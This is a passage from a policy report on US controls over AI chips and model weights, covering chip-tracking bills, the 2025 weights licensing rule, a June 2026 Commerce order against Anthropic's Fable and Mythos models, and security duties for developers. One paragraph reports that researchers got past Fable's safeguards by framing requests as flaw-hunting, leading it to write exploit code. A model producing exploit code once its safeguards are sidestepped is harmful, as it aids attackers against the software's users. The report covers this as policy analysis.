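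The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chip makers to tell the government when they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That would address a gap in Nvidia's new compliance system, under which such suspicions stay inside the company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters include members of both parties and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Dorsey (2026) also supports it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. Trade associations have been the main opponents, although Nvidia's own position has softened.

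The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict which chip sales the government may permit. The December version would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would also limit remote access. Under the House version, Congress could block an export license by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January, over the objections of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks argued that it would limit the president's freedom to act.

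President Trump says he also wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would change little at first. Supporters value it mainly because a president couldn't reverse it as quickly as Trump reversed the policy on the H200. The immediate cost to Nvidia would also be small, because it already tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

Two other bills that the April report recommended had not reached the same stage. The SCALE Act would base chip export limits on how much China can produce itself. The STOP Shells Act would write into law the suspended rule that extends Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. A third, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over rented chips, and Nvidia now says it supports that. The defense bill also contains the MATCH Act, which tightens controls on chipmaking machines.

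### Which proposals have the best support

The list below ranks measures for tracking chips and policing sales from best supported to least supported. It omits the AI OVERWATCH Act because the Act's value depends more on how much American chips would help Chinese AI than on how enforceable the rules are.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks by independent inspectors | Dummy servers and missing boxed chips | Well-documented need; other fields use inspections, but random returns are untried |
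| Timed location checks | Installed chips that later move | Sound physics and a working prototype; no large test against smugglers |
| More staff and money for BIS | Few inspections and slow follow-up | Clear shortage; effect depends on officials' willingness to act |
| Fewer exceptions for foundry customers | Designers who hide the real buyer | One very large loss; no public case that used these exceptions |
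| Rewards for informants | Insiders who know but say nothing | A similar program for securities fraud |
| Higher fines and executives' signatures | Weak incentives to ask questions | Plausible reasoning, little measurement |
| Radios and locks built into chips | Relayed replies and removed software | Simulations and designs |

Inspections rank above timed checks here because the largest alleged losses involved machines that were missing or had never gone into service, which a landmark can't contact. Timed checks could reasonably rank first, since they are cheaper than inspections and could run every day. In September 2026, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged signals from chips to be the cheapest option that the Chip Security Act allowed. The two methods also work well together, because inspectors could concentrate on sites whose chips had stopped replying or had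 never replied.

The new law's effect will depend a lot on what Commerce accepts as "inventory monitoring". An earlier draft of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee, would have allowed certificates from American-headquartered companies as well as site audits and timed signals. If Commerce accepts a customer's own count without an independent check, smugglers could satisfy the law with the same false inventories they have allegedly used already.

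## Licenses and security rules for model data

A company whose model weights are stolen still has the original file, so an inspector can't detect the theft by looking for something missing, as they could with a chip. Rules for model data therefore have to prevent theft. The United States has twice tried to put AI models under export license, first through a published rule that it never enforced and then through a private letter that it withdrew after 18 days. Neither directly required AI developers in the United States to protect their weights well.

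### The license requirement for closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer needed a license to send such weights to any other country. By default, BIS would deny a license for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. The entry also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on American chips.

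BIS exempted weights that anyone could download. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a better open model. Exempting these closed models was sensible, since there is little point in requiring a license for a model when a rival can download one that is just as powerful.

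Companies from the allied countries could store controlled weights in most of the world without a license if the data center met certain security conditions. Under the text of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the weights had to be on machines that no other organization used, and the rooms holding the servers could have no windows. An accredited outside assessor also had to certify the data center every year against the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services.

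The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow interface that the operator had thoroughly reviewed. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second. Any popular AI service sends out answers much faster than that, so in practice the narrow interface would have been the main protection.

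These conditions applied to weights stored abroad and to data centers that wanted advance approval to receive chips. A developer that kept its weights in California and did not seek that approval had no new duty to protect them. BIS postponed the main security conditions until January 2026 and never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it removed the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, so nobody knows how well the conditions would have worked.

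### The order to Anthropic

The second attempt began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to give any foreign person access to Fable 5, which the company sold to the public, or Mythos 5, which it offered to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

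Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards by asking it to look for flaws in software, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that many existing models could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could test its claims about what other models can do.

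On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The list included about 100 organizations, according to Moon (2026) in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable remained unavailable. At the time, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

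Commerce withdrew the license requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model while the company refined the filter. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release and to share information about misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

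### What the order could and could not do

The order shows that the government can take a model off the market within hours if the developer complies. It also gave officials enough leverage to obtain promises that no statute required. But it was a very imprecise way to keep a model from foreign military intelligence, because it also cut off American hospitals and software companies.

A more precise license would require AI companies to know their users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect a great many identity documents. The people officials most want to exclude are the most likely to use false documents, as the resellers who serve distillers already do.

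The legal basis is uncertain too. Commerce relied partly on a power to control exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, yet its order covered all foreign persons worldwide. The order also treated answering questions over the internet as a controlled release of technology. Mondaq notes that this treatment contradicts three BIS advisory opinions, and that one customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the poor legal fit to the weights staying in the United States while people elsewhere use the models.

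Lawyers and policy analysts have also objected to governing by private letter. Only the company that receives a letter learns what the government wants, so its competitors have to guess. Hoefer warns that a series of these decisions can become a framework before anyone has designed one. Mondaq suggests publishing technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer could see which models worried officials.

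Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so frequent orders like this one could push allies toward the suppliers the US government is trying to hold back.

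None of this protected the weights from theft. The order changed who could query the models, but the weights stayed on the same servers with the same defenses. Thieves don't apply for licenses, and breaking into a company's network was already a crime. A company whose weights are stolen generally hasn't exported them, so a license requirement gives it little extra reason to improve its security. Licensing helps against theft only if the government requires good security to get a license, as the 2025 rule did for weights stored abroad.

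### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried to control software exports before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key by trying the values in turn, which took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

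Strong encryption spread abroad despite export controls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared on the internet outside the United States. Customs officials investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it.

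A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Hoefer says the debates that followed the encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. They left open how far the Constitution protects someone who wants to publish it. A court might give less protection to model weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't read.

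The comparison with export controls on encryption is an argument against controlling open-weight models, because governments can't recall them once they are released, just as they couldn't recall the encryption program PGP. The comparison is weaker for closed models. Mathematicians around the world knew how to build strong encryption, so the encryption controls mainly restricted American sellers. But only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and they already want to keep the weights secret.

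Export controls can also harm defenders, as they did with encryption. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. The June 2026 order did similar harm, since Mythos's users included organizations that were looking for flaws to fix.

### Existing duties to protect weights

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or staff. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by promising modest security and providing it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which the law treats a developer as large.

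New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Lohn calls the cyber defenses required by the two laws "abstract".

The European Union has stricter rules. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the buildings that house them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice from July 2025. Each signatory names the attackers its security is meant to stop, which must include private outsiders and insiders. Signatories should also run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, or use other measures that achieve the same aim. They must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, to European regulators within five days. Unlike California's rule, this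 applies even if nobody has died or been injured. The code still lets signatories decide whether they need to stop a foreign intelligence service.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. An outside auditor could still improve security if companies let it test their defenses against a demanding standard.

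### Requiring a level of security

Lohn wants a specific federal standard for the companies that California's law already covers, since they can afford some spending on security. If Congress won't pass one, he suggests copying the approach used for pipelines and railways, where the Transportation Security Administration issued binding cybersecurity directives under Biden and kept them under Trump. He says it "may be possible" for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the equivalent agency for information technology, to do the same, but he describes it as understaffed after layoffs. He also proposes that Congress demand security assurances before it gives AI developers energy, water, financial support or regulatory relief, which would give officials leverage over companies that export nothing.

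Officials could tie the required protection to a model's abilities, using RAND's security levels or a similar scale. A model no more capable than those anyone can download might need only ordinary business security, while one that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system would need defenses against states. However, a developer can't measure a model's abilities until it has trained at least part of the model, and it needs the special buildings and hardware for those defenses years earlier. A workable rule would have to use forecasts or a measure known in advance, such as the number of training operations.

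Officials would also have to require a level of security that companies can reach. No company could reach RAND's highest security level in 2024, and experts disagreed about which measures would stop a state from stealing model data. If a rule required that level now, developers would have to stop work or pretend to comply. A rule that set a lower level and a date for raising it would be easier to enforce, but until then the best models would be exposed to the most capable thieves.

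Independent audits would make such a rule more credible. The 2025 rule relied on assessors whom the government had already accredited for cloud services, so it would not have required a new profession of auditors. Their certificates would have shown that a data center followed a long list of controls, but only a break-in test can suggest that a skilled team could not get in.

Strict security costs money and slows research. A hypothetical program costing $50 million a year would consume a tenth of the revenue of the smallest developer that California defines as large, but very little of a market leader's. Lost time may matter more to the leaders. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, a rule would shorten that lead by one month, and a theft would eliminate it. Judged only by months of lead, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. A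 rule could do that by closing an easy route to the weights, but not by only adding paperwork.

### Breach reports and government warnings

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among 10 leading needs, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked a strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. The paper also proposes that the government share classified intelligence about threats with AI companies.

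There is a clear case for requiring companies to report any serious theft of model data, whether or not anyone got hurt. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum, although the FBI was much better placed to judge whether a foreign government was involved. Reports would also let investigators compare cases across companies, and one intruder's methods might reveal a second theft that the victim had missed.

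The way Commerce treated Anthropic in June could make companies reluctant to tell the government about their own weaknesses, for fear of a similar response. A few days after Amazon's finding reached officials, a rival's product disappeared from the market. Reports would probably be more candid if the law kept them confidential and limited how regulators could use them, although confidentiality could also hide negligence from customers.

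Lohn says the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center can also warn companies about threats and learn from those companies about attacks. Companies need staff with security clearances to receive classified briefings, and they have to act on what they hear. Nvidia, for example, kept selling to Megaspeed for months after officials had shared their worries about it.

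### Access limits and staff vetting

Limiting how many people can copy a model's weights leaves a foreign intelligence service fewer people to bribe or threaten. It also makes vetting fairer. Suppose 2,000 employees can reach the weights and two of them are spies. A background check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people will flag about 100 honest employees and one or two spies, so nearly everyone flagged is innocent. If only 50 people have access, the same check wrongly flags two or three. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever spies are rare.

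The 2025 rule vetted people by their past employers. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not enter an approved data center without an escort. Anyone who had worked for a Chinese company had to be checked further for continuing ties. The June 2026 letter restricted access by nationality instead, so for two weeks Anthropic needed a license to let its British or Canadian researchers use the models they had helped build.

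Vetting by nationality would seriously harm American AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Lohn wants the US government to attract more foreign researchers, because those who stay strengthen American companies and weaken their rivals. He adds that American policies that repelled foreign talent have already helped China's recruiters.

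Broad suspicion can make scientists consider leaving, as American universities have seen. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage, but the program also pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding. Several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the program in February 2022, after concluding that it had helped create a perception of bias against people with ties to China. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the true share may be lower, but if even a fraction of that share left an AI company, the loss would be serious.

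Suspicion can also make a company less secure. Lohn says Beijing has both tempted and coerced researchers to return to China. An engineer whose relatives receive a threatening visit is a victim who could warn the company, but will probably say nothing if speaking up is likely to mean losing the job. Companies can reduce this problem by vetting everyone with access the same way, whatever their origin, and by letting staff report pressure without automatic punishment.

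Checks at hiring can't detect misconduct that begins later. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, and his known dealings with Chinese start-ups began about three years later. Monitoring for large uploads and undisclosed outside jobs would have been much more useful than a better interview. Such monitoring also applies to every employee, so the company doesn't have to guess who looks disloyal.

### Guarding weights when near-equals are free

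If Chinese developers publish models only half a year behind the best American ones, a thief seems to gain little that he couldn't soon download. Anthropic made a similar argument when it defended Fable, naming the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 among those that could find the same flaws.

The objection holds for most uses, and the rules already account for it. The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and the European code exempts such models from its security duties. Developers can therefore guard a model less closely once it falls behind the best open one, which also limits the cost.

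That argument is less convincing for the newest models. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the best closed models could fully exploit about half of the browser flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 could fully exploit none. An attacker who stole one of these closed models would have gained an ability that he couldn't get from a downloadable model. The models most worth stealing may be those that a developer has finished but not released, because outsiders have had the least time to match them. Training methods can also remain valuable after the model they produced is obsolete, but California's requirement to describe security covers only weights.

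### Comparing the proposals with known cases

| Proposal | Known case it fits | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breach reporting | OpenAI's forum, 2023 | The FBI would have heard within days or weeks |
| Limits on access | Mythos, April 2026; Fireworks AI | One contractor's or employee's login would have opened less |
| Monitoring of staff | Ding at Google | Google might have noticed the uploads months earlier |
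| Break-in tests | Three hosting companies that Wiz entered in 2024 | The companies would have found the flaws themselves |
| Vetting at hiring | None clearly | Ding's known Chinese ventures came later |
| Defenses against states | None confirmed | Unknown |
| Government threat briefings | None public | Unknown |
| Licenses for weights | None | Ding's copying was already a crime |

The first four proposals address failures that have happened, and companies could adopt them fairly quickly. But the law would have to cover companies that host models as well as those that develop them. Fireworks and the firms whose systems Wiz entered mainly host other people's models, so a duty that applied only to developers of the largest models would have missed them.

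The case for defenses against foreign governments rests on judgments about how much those governments want the weights, how good their hackers are and how much damage a stolen model could do. No publicly known theft has provided evidence on any of them. Waiting for a confirmed case before requiring such defenses would be poor policy, because they take years to build and nobody can take back a stolen file. But legislators who accept that argument still have only divided expert opinion to guide them on how much to spend.
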